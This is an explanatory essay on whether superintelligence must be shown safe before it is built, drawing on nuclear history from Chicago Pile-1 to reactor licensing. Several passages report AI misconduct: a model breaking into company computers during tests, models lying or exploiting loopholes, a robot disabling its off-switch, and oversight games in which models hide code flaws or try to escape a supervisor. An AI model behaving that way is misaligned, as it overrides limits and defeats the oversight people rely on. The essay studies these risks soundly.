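# Must safety come before power? The precondition argument for superintelligence and its historical analogies

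## What it means for safety to come first

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies intend to build one, and some insiders think it is close. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in the autumn of 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Many scientists and public figures reply that nobody should build such a system, or at least use it, before someone has shown that it is safe. They point to nuclear reactors, airliners and medicines as technologies that societies already treat this way. Their demand is an instance of the precondition claim, which holds that a technology must meet a test of safety before some stage of its development or use may begin. The alternative is add-on safety, which people develop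 once a technology is in use, usually in response to accidents.

Safety here mostly concerns how the system itself would behave. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, found that careful writers on the subject dismiss the malevolent robot of the films. They worry instead about an indifferent system, which pursues some goal very effectively and does great damage on the way because the goal makes no allowance for the people affected. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard with present methods because engineers do not write out a model's behaviour line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) explains that an automated training process sets hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights, and that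 nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal. Some definitions of safety include more than alignment. A perfectly aligned system would still help a user who intended harm, so some add protection against misuse. Others add control, the ability to correct or stop the system whatever it is pursuing.

"Safety must come first" can be an instruction or a prediction. The normative reading is an instruction that people ought not to use a technology until it is safe, even if they could. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, took this position before Canada's House of Commons in March 2026. He told members that it is "not acceptable to deploy" models that could evade human control, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

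On the descriptive reading, "safety comes first" is a prediction that people cannot in practice use a technology's power until the technology is safe, because an unsafe version breaks, injures its owner or does something the owner didn't ask for. If this is true, a company that wants the power has to make the technology safe to get it, even if no law requires it to.

One dangerous technology that people used profitably for decades is enough to refute the descriptive reading as a general rule, but not the normative reading, because people often do what they ought not to do. Evidence that engineers only ever learned to make dangerous technologies safe by using them could weaken the normative reading.

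### Stages and standards of proof

A safety condition has to apply to a particular stage, which could be building, first operation, release or wide use. Building an AI model means training it, the long computation that sets its weights. First operation begins when anyone runs the trained model. This includes evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do, and internal deployment, which is the developer's use of the model inside the company before or without a public release. Release gives outsiders access to the model. Wide use begins when so many people and institutions depend on the model that withdrawing it would harm them.

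A safety condition set at an earlier stage protects against more, but there is less evidence available to meet it. Before training, there is no system to test. By the time of release, the developer has test results, but it has also been running the model for weeks or months, which carries its own risks. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that its model Claude had broken into three companies' computers during tests that a faulty set-up had left connected to the internet. The article is mainly about a joint statement in which more than 20 world leaders ask for mandatory testing before deployment. That condition applies at release, so by itself it does not cover harm during the tests.

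Putting safety first also requires a standard for showing that a technology is safe. Under the laxest standard, the technology goes ahead unless a critic can produce evidence of danger. A stricter standard requires the developer to demonstrate safety before going on. The usual way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. An AI developer might claim that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, divide that claim into smaller ones about the model's knowledge, its filters and the company's monitoring, and attach test results to each. Because a safety case covers only a particular use, a case for a model that answers questions in a chat window does not carry over to the same model running unattended with access to a company's servers.

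Regulators can also set a numerical limit and require the calculated risk to stay below it, as nuclear regulators came to do. The usefulness of such a limit depends on how well they can work out whether a system meets it. Scher and colleagues apply this kind of limit when they call a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and observe that other industries take stringent measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. But their 10% summarises expert opinion, and nobody has calculated it from how the systems work. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, gives the same figure and concedes that "nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times reports.

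Expert consensus is a different kind of standard because it depends on whether qualified people agree, and they decide what evidence is convincing. A developer could easily meet one of the other standards without meeting this one, for example by completing a safety case that half the field rejects.

### Wiener, Russell, Tegmark and Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, set out much of the argument in a lecture in December 1959. The printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), begins with checkers programs that learned from the record of past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener inferred that a machine can escape its maker's effective control through speed alone, without being more intelligent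 in general, because people may not understand what it was doing until long after it has finished. He wrote that, to ward off disaster, human understanding of such machines should develop "pari passu" (at an equal pace) with their performance.

Keeping pace is a weaker demand than safety first, and a developer who improved understanding and performance together would meet it at every stage. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, made nearly the same demand as Wiener in September 2026, when she said that AI safety capabilities "must advance alongside" AI capabilities, according to CNA. Wiener makes a stronger demand later in the paper, for machines that nobody can interrupt. If a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete, he says, they had better be "quite sure" beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the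 one they really desire. His example is a bottle factory instructed to maximise production, which may bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

Wiener also saw why experience might not be available. No one could train a machine for push-button war on real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. The programmers would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Anyone who hopes to establish the safety of a superintelligence in simulation, or on weaker systems, faces the same problem.

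Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared AI with civil engineering. Bridge builders, he remarks, do not treat "not falling down" as a separate field, because keeping a bridge up is part of building it. In his 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he summarises this as "It's not AI Ethics, it's AI". In the standard approach, he argues, people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. But people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly, so a machine that is better at optimising produces a worse outcome. Russell would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and that treat human behaviour as evidence about it.

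Russell illustrates the difference with an off-switch. A robot whose fixed objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own switch, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. A robot that is uncertain about human preferences leaves the switch alone, because it infers that the human would turn it off only if it were doing something wrong, which it aims to avoid. Russell states as a theorem that such a robot is "provably beneficial". The proof is about an idealised game between one robot and one human, and Russell lists "many humans" and "non-rational humans" among the extensions of the basic theory. A theorem of this kind supports a design but falls short of demonstrating that a running system is safe.

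The bridge remark is probably the best support for the descriptive reading, because a bridge that falls down is no use to whoever paid for it. Russell's slides also contain a counterexample. Social media algorithms were designed to maximise clicks, and in his account they did this partly by changing people to make them more predictable. He calls the result a catastrophe. The companies used the algorithms anyway, because most of the harm fell on other people. The descriptive reading seems strong only where whoever controls the power also suffers from its failures, and suffers soon enough to change course.

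Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk. His book *Life 3.0* gives a reason why add-on safety might stop working, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*. People invented fire, messed up repeatedly, and then invented the fire extinguisher, fire alarm and fire department. This worked because accidents were few and limited enough for the benefits to outweigh them. As technology grows more powerful, Tegmark argues, it must reach a point where a single accident could outweigh all the benefits. He told IEEE Spectrum that nuclear weapons and superintelligent AI are the technologies with which "we don't want to learn from mistakes".

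The argument compares a technology's benefit with the harm done while learning to make it safe. Suppose the technology yields a total benefit *B*, and engineers need *n* accidents, each doing harm *h*, before they know how to prevent the next one. Learning from mistakes is worth it as long as *nh* is less than *B*. More power raises *B*, but it may raise *h* faster, and once *h* exceeds *B*, a single accident outweighs the whole benefit. This reasoning assumes that only full-scale accidents teach the necessary lessons. Much of the dispute over superintelligence is about whether small failures, in weaker systems or under containment, can teach them too. If they can, the harm done while learning can stay low even though the finished technology could do enormous harm.

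Tegmark concluded in the book that society should rely less on trial and error as technology becomes more powerful. He told PRI (2017) that he thought stopping technology was impossible, and that people should try to win the race between its growing power and the wisdom with which they manage it. Eight years later his institute asked for a prohibition. The positions are compatible, since a ban on one kind of system leaves the rest of technology alone, but the emphasis has shifted.

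Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. on the precondition claim in June 2024. In their founding notice, they promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the first product would be safe superintelligence, and that by "safe" he meant safe like nuclear safety, as opposed to "trust and safety", the industry's term for moderating content and abuse. The comparison conveys how bad a failure could be and that protection should be engineered into the system. Under this plan, safety is a condition for releasing the system, but the company would build and run it before it could meet that condition. Because the company would sell nothing in the meantime, it would also miss whatever it might have learned from earlier products.

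### The argument as premises

Together these texts yield an argument that one can write down:

1. A failure of superintelligence could be irreversible.
2. Safety will not arrive by default, as a by-product of making systems more capable or of selling them.
3. Waiting can produce safety, because people can use the time for work that succeeds.
4. Waiting is possible: everyone able to build the system will hold off, or others can make them.

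Therefore nobody should take superintelligence past the chosen stage until it has met the chosen standard of proof.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If failures are reversible, developers can learn by trial and error. If safety comes by default, the rule is unnecessary. If waiting produces no progress on safety, the rule either postpones the accident or becomes a permanent ban, which needs a different defence. And if some developers will not wait, the rule delays only the more careful ones, so someone less careful builds superintelligence first.

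Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, rely on all four premises. They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI, and even wars that AI sets off, but could not undo the rise of systems able to disempower it permanently. For the second premise, they point to easier problems that remain unsolved: people can still trick current models into producing what their developers tried to block, and the models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users. Some people in the industry share this view of alignment. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge the difficulty with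 the fourth premise. If the United States alone halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so they want an agreement that binds every country.

The third premise gets the least argument. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to last "potentially decades" and suppose that researchers would use it to solve alignment. But they also say that far tougher alignment problems are likely to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, researchers who stay below those levels may never meet the problems they are meant to solve. Wiener raised a more radical doubt by comparing the machine to a slave. People want it to be both intelligent and subservient, he argued, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". If he was right, no amount of waiting will give people full control of a completely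 intelligent machine.

The rival view is that people learn to make a technology safe by building and using it, so nobody can yet know enough to meet a demand for safety beforehand. The usual example is the turbojet, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun cites as a machine that engineers made reliable by refining it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public version of the precondition claim is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would last until the public strongly supported going ahead and a "broad scientific consensus" held that the work would be safe and controllable. According to *FLI Open Letters*, the institute had asked laboratories in a 2023 letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six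 months, and the letter drew 31,810 signatures. That letter did not require proof of safety before training resumed, whereas the Statement's prohibition has no end date and would lift only once both conditions were met.

The signatories are an unusual mixture. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell beside Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a papal adviser on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of the launch, according to a Future of Life Institute newsletter. The latest total on the institute's list of open letters, displayed in June 2026, is 134,015,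 which it had already reached by February. The Statement's own site has shown a lower number, 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Both figures show how far the campaign spread, but they do not measure scientific consensus.

Only one of the two conditions, consensus, concerns safety. The public might not want a system even if every expert trusted it, so the Statement requires more than the precondition claim does. It doesn't specify how much public support is needed, or from which public. The institute did commission a US poll, but accounts of the result differ. Fortune (2025) reports that 64% of adults thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is "provably safe and controllable". Hardin describes the same 64% as supporting a wait until there is scientific agreement on the point, which is a different standard from proof. Tegmark's summary, that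 "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", departs further from the poll. It appears to be based on the finding that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, so the 95% would include everyone who was unsure or wanted modest regulation.

The statements Hardin collects show that the signatories also differ over the standard. Bengio wants science to determine how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse, a standard that ordinary tools such as kitchen knives do not meet. Russell says the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely requires adequate safety measures. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official at the US National Security Council, says that until developers and their funders know such a technology cannot escape human control, "it must not be unleashed". His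 test depends on what developers know, and "unleashed" sounds more like release than building. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also shifts the focus to release, describing a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely". The Statement's wording covers development, so a company may not build the system and then test whether it is safe to release. Experts must first agree that building it will be safe.

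The word "consensus" gives doubters a kind of veto, though the Statement does not specify how many doubters are enough to block it. Experts already disagree deeply over much smaller matters. When Hinton, Bengio and some 400 scientists called in the autumn of 2026 for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems, LeCun did not sign and attributed the recent security incidents to engineering failures, as The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* reports. Under the Statement, his confidence would not be enough to lift the prohibition, because the people who are worried would still need to be persuaded.

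Even the definition of superintelligence varies. The Statement's preamble describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release sets a lower bar of "most" cognitive tasks. Andrea Miotti heads ControlAI, a nonprofit that has circulated a draft ban in the US Congress. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". Under that definition, a controllable system would not be superintelligence, so the condition that development proceed controllably could never be met and the prohibition would be permanent.

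"Development" raises the most practical difficulty, since nobody can tell beforehand which training run will yield a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who offer their agreement as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice, use the amount of computation as a stand-in. They would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Both models were already public when Scher and colleagues wrote, and neither is generally considered a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms get more capability out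 of the same computation every year. Making a ban on developing superintelligence enforceable would therefore also mean forbidding new training runs on the scale of models that people already use.

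## The first reactor and the first atomic bomb

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, examined a danger posed by the first nuclear reactor and another posed by the bomb itself before the first trial of each. Arthur Compton, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, had a say in both cases. The reactor's builders could approach the danger gradually and take measurements on the way, but the bomb's designers had to rely on calculation because the only direct test was a nuclear explosion.

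### Chicago Pile-1

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei. Physicists describe this chain reaction with the multiplication factor *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady level, and the reactor is critical. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially.

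Enrico Fermi's team assembled the reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in the autumn of 1942 in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. They stacked graphite in layers, with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide embedded in it. Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so each new layer raised *k*.

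*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team predicted the pile's critical size so that they would not reach it by accident. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and even a pile below the critical size multiplies them, so the neutron count at the centre climbs as *k* approaches 1. Every night the team left an indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that reading. This ratio would stay constant as the pile grew if the lattice had a *k* of exactly 1 at infinite size, but it fell from 390 at the 15th layer to 149 at the 36th and 9.5 at the 54th. By extending the curve to zero, Fermi could predict before the layer was laid that the pile would become critical at about the 56th. The team stopped at the 57th, and with all the controls out *k* was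 about 1.0006.

At a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction grew slowly enough for a person to control because some neutrons were delayed. Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission, and in a graphite pile a generation of these prompt neutrons lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. With prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled about every second. But some 0.65% of neutrons come from fission products that decay later, after about 13 seconds on average. Including them lengthens the average generation to about 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13, or nearly 0.09 seconds, and the doubling time to more than a minute. Fermi recorded a doubling about every minute. Above a *k* of about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves, and nobody could move a rod fast enough to stop it.

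The control rods were strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and any one of them could hold the pile below critical. Magnets held two more safety rods outside the pile. If the neutron count passed a set limit, the magnets released the rods and weights pulled them in. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*, Walter Zinn operated an emergency rod by hand from the balcony, and Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut that rod's rope with an axe. Hilberry later said he had felt "silly as hell". Three other men stood above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution.

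On 2 December 1942 George Weil pulled out the last control rod in steps. *The First Atomic File* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1949), a narrative based on the participants' accounts, describes Fermi calculating before each step where the neutron count would level off, then checking the instruments against his prediction. When the count finally kept rising, Fermi let the power reach about half a watt before the automatic rods shut the pile down.

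The pile had no radiation shielding or cooling system, as OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, points out. It also lacked a containment building, the sealed structure that regulators later expected around power reactors. The team had surrounded it with a tent of balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air if the pile needed help to become critical. Fermi had persuaded Compton that his calculations ruled out a runaway reaction. When someone asked Fermi what he would do if anything went wrong, he said he would "walk away – leisurely", according to the Nuclear Museum. The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission still called the trial "a possibly catastrophic experiment", conducted in one of the most densely populated parts of the country.

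The builders themselves judged the pile safe before they first operated it. No outside body reviewed their safety case, and the people of Chicago did not know it existed. The evidence was still good, because much of it came from measurements of the pile itself. Fermi's advance estimates were slightly wrong. From the size at which the pile became critical, he concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated the multiplication factor by 0.003 or 0.004. That is several times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded 1, and about half the margin that delayed neutrons provide. A team that had built to the calculated size without taking readings would have had a much more reactive pile than it expected.

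### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The bomb raised a worse possibility, that it might burn the whole atmosphere. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recounts how the physicist Edward Teller noticed in the summer of 1942 that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything the Earth had known. At high enough temperatures, light nuclei collide so violently that they fuse and release energy. If the bomb made nitrogen in the air fuse, the heat might make the neighbouring air fuse as well, and the reaction might keep spreading. The same worry applied to hydrogen in the oceans. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

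Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that this could not happen. The fullest published version of the argument is report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first bomb test. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, Jaan Tallinn (2015), a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, instead places LA-602 six months before the test and calls it probably the first piece of existential risk research. The physicists did study the question before the test, but a report that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote in 1943 remains unpublished, so it is uncertain how closely LA-602 follows the argument the physicists relied on in July 1945.

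LA-602 treats the question as an energy budget. Suppose a mass of air is already hot enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion adds energy to the nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons through collisions. The electrons radiate energy as they swerve past nuclei, and this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. As long as it stays above 1, the air cools and the reaction stops.

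Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei react whenever they touch, which gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10<sup>-24</sup> square centimetres). By comparison, the measured target area for neutrons striking nitrogen was about an eighth of a barn at most. The three also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), at the high end of the plausible range, and that all of this energy stayed in place to heat the air.

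Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but the ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter. The text gives a ratio of only about 2.5 near 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees, and the abstract gives about 1.6 just beyond that temperature. The report calls this disquieting. However, the hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres to retain its energy, and to heat that much air a fission bomb would have to burn some 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium with perfect efficiency. The Trinity bomb held a few kilograms. In a still larger fireball, light scattering off the hot electrons would carry away more of their energy, an effect whose discovery had won Compton his Nobel Prize. The abstract, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that this scattering "will make a chain reaction in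 air impossible".

The last page of the report is more cautious than the abstract. It leaves open a distant chance that some less simple mode of burning could sustain itself, and recommends further work because the argument is complex and lacks good experimental foundations. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. They calculated that an ocean with twenty times the actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could burn, but only if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

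### Compton's three in a million

In a 1959 magazine feature based on an interview with Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Popular accounts often give three in a million as Compton's estimate of the risk itself. The figure comes from Buck's report of what he remembered seventeen years later.

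The number has also changed in the retelling. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, ten times the original figure. The technology site dev.ua, relaying The Guardian, gives "slightly less than 1 in 3 million", about a ninth of the original figure.

None of these numbers can be derived from LA-602. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies. Turning it into a probability would have required an estimate of how likely the physics or the arithmetic was to be wrong, and there is no sign of such an estimate in the report. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, did not give odds either. In a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314, a Physics Forums user, he recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Teller was a little less categorical. He wrote to Fermi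 in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Compton may well have named a limit, but his figure is poor evidence that anyone calculated the probability of destroying the world.

### Castle Bravo and the chance of a mistake

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's main fuel was lithium, which has two common isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs, assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute and predicted a yield of 5 megatons. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, which released tritium, a very effective fusion fuel. Ord reports that more of the energy came from lithium-7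 than from lithium-6. The yield was triple the prediction and over a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Ord uses the accident to question the earlier success. Before a trial that might end humanity, he argues, people should demand less than a 1% chance of a major calculation error. Yet scientists from the same laboratory made such an error on a calculation that had taken them much longer, at a time when they knew more about fusion. The total risk has two parts:

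*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster | sound argument) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster | flawed argument) × *P*(flawed)

A good calculation can bring the first part close to zero but does not reduce the second. Suppose, for illustration, that an argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if it does. The second part alone is then ten in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. An independent check could lower that risk.

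One reply is that LA-602 calculated an upper limit, whereas the Bravo designers wanted a best estimate of the yield. Neglecting one reaction was enough to make that estimate wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed that nitrogen reacted about as readily as geometry allowed, and they had checked the other ingredients, including protons from steam rising off a heated ocean. A surprise would have had to exceed these extreme assumptions to overturn their conclusion. It is therefore much more secure than the Bravo prediction, though an upper limit still covers only the processes that someone has thought of. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist from outside the field, made that objection in early 1946, before the first underwater test. He doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far into new territory.

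The wartime record also suggests that such mistakes are caught when a separate team checks the work. The Americans assumed for two years that a uranium bomb could work with slow neutrons, until the British told them it would fizzle. The British mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, and the Americans corrected them. The Germans made a similar graphite error and never found out, because nobody outside was checking their work. The ignition calculation had no separate team to check it. Wartime secrecy excluded outside reviewers, and the people doing the sums badly wanted the bomb to be possible. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding, and a second group to work through the problem independently. The project could have done both without breaking secrecy.

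### The Compton constant

Writers on AI often refer to the atomic bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, including Ord's. Critics of the analogy usually object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful throughout the economy and private companies develop much of it. Hatz replies that we can learn from a comparison even where the cases differ. Ord says his study offers hints from a related case and warns against treating it as a detailed guide.

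The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports Max Tegmark's view that AI companies should, before releasing all-powerful systems, repeat the kind of calculation that preceded Trinity. Each company would calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said, according to PC Gamer. He believes that if several companies calculated the number in a standard way, the results would create political pressure to act.

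The term comes from a paper by Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark. They studied a proposal for controlling superintelligence in which a weaker, trusted AI system supervises a stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. To measure how supervision changes with the difference in ability, they had language models play four games in which one model tries to deceive or escape and another tries to stop it. In one game, the first model hides a flaw in a computer program and the second looks for it. They then extrapolated the results to a much stronger opponent and estimated that supervision would succeed less than 15% of the time in three of the games. In the fourth, a debate game, it would succeed about half the time, which is about as often as a judge who guesses at random.

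Tegmark has said that he calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is close to the failure rate in three of the four games, but the games do not establish it. The models were instructed to deceive, and the paper says that more realistic tests would have to come first. The games measured how well some current models supervise others in simplified contests, which is useful to know but very different from the probability that a superintelligence escapes.

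The paper also shows why a single estimate of the risk may not be enough. If supervision has to succeed again with each new system, and each attempt has an independent chance *p* of permanent failure, the probability of still being in control after *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At *p* = 1%, it falls to one half after 69 attempts. The ignition question, by contrast, concerned a fixed fact about nitrogen, so once one bomb had failed to ignite the air, there was no reason to worry about a second bomb of the same kind.

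The wartime physicists had equations for how fast each reaction that might burn the air would release energy and how fast the heat would radiate away, so they could compare the two rates. Teller raised the alarm and then accepted the answer, because he and his critics were arguing about the same quantities. Nobody has equations like these for an AI system escaping control, so a company that agreed to calculate its Compton constant would not know which quantities to compare. Estimates therefore differ widely. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put it at 10–20%.

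## Nuclear power plants

Fermi's team judged for themselves that Chicago Pile-1 was safe to start. Today, anyone who wants to run a nuclear power plant must first convince a government regulator that it is safe, which is why people who want a safety condition on superintelligence so often mention reactors. But American companies had been running commercial reactors for almost thirty years before the government adopted numerical limits on their risk, which it did in response to a meltdown.

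### Permission to build and permission to run

Nearly all the nuclear plants now running in the United States were licensed in two steps, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, describes in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. A company first applies for a construction permit, which allows it to build a plant but not to operate it. It submits a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and financial information, and the NRC decides whether they give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public. When the plant is nearly finished, the company applies for an operating licence. Lochbaum (2014) points out in *Nuclear Licensing* that each step was a separate legal process in which opponents could object. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence, which covers construction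 and, subject to conditions, operation.

The first step is possible because engineers can predict much of a reactor's behaviour from its drawings. An AI developer could not predict a model's behaviour in comparable detail before training it.

Reviewers look for defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that no single failure harms the public. Metal tubes hold the fuel, and they sit in a steel vessel inside a containment building. The fuel needs cooling even after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat. Just after shutdown this heat is about 7% of full power, or some 200 megawatts in a large plant, and without cooling the fuel can melt within hours. Spare pumps and generators keep water moving if the normal supply fails.

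Early regulators could not calculate how often a plant's safety systems would fail. Instead, they chose a few severe accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and required the plant to withstand each one even if a safety component failed at the same time.

### Calculating the frequency of a meltdown

Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues introduced probabilistic risk assessment to the industry with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts start from an initiating event, trace what happens when each safety system works or fails, and draw the possibilities as an event tree.

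Take a plant that loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 a year. Diesel generators should then run the cooling pumps, but they fail 1 time in 100. If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam should take over, and it fails 1 time in 50. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
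|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 | Core cooled |
| Fail | Works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.98 | 0.00049 | Core cooled |
| Fail | Fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

The last line gives one damaged core in 100,000 years. Analysts repeat the calculation for burst pipes, fires and every other initiating event they can think of, then add the results to get the plant's core-damage frequency. They can do this without damaging a reactor because pumps and generators are common, and engineers can start them thousands of times and count the failures.

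Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the pump is no more likely to fail when the diesels fail. If 1 power cut in 500 came from a flood that also disabled both systems, floods alone would damage the core 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001 times a year. This is ten times the figure in the table, and it brings the total to about once in 9,000 years. Making the diesels and the pump ten times more reliable would hardly help, because the flood would still disable both.

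Something like this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. An earthquake cut the outside power supply, and then a tsunami flooded the diesel generators. Three reactors melted down. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) notes that the owners had decided the height of the seawall and the position of the generators before construction began.

The calculations can also be unreliable in more ordinary ways. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and owner. The original assessments made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times more likely than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to 2. The group also reported that a backup shutdown system in General Electric's plants had been much less reliable in use than estimated.

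### The 1986 safety goals and the accident record

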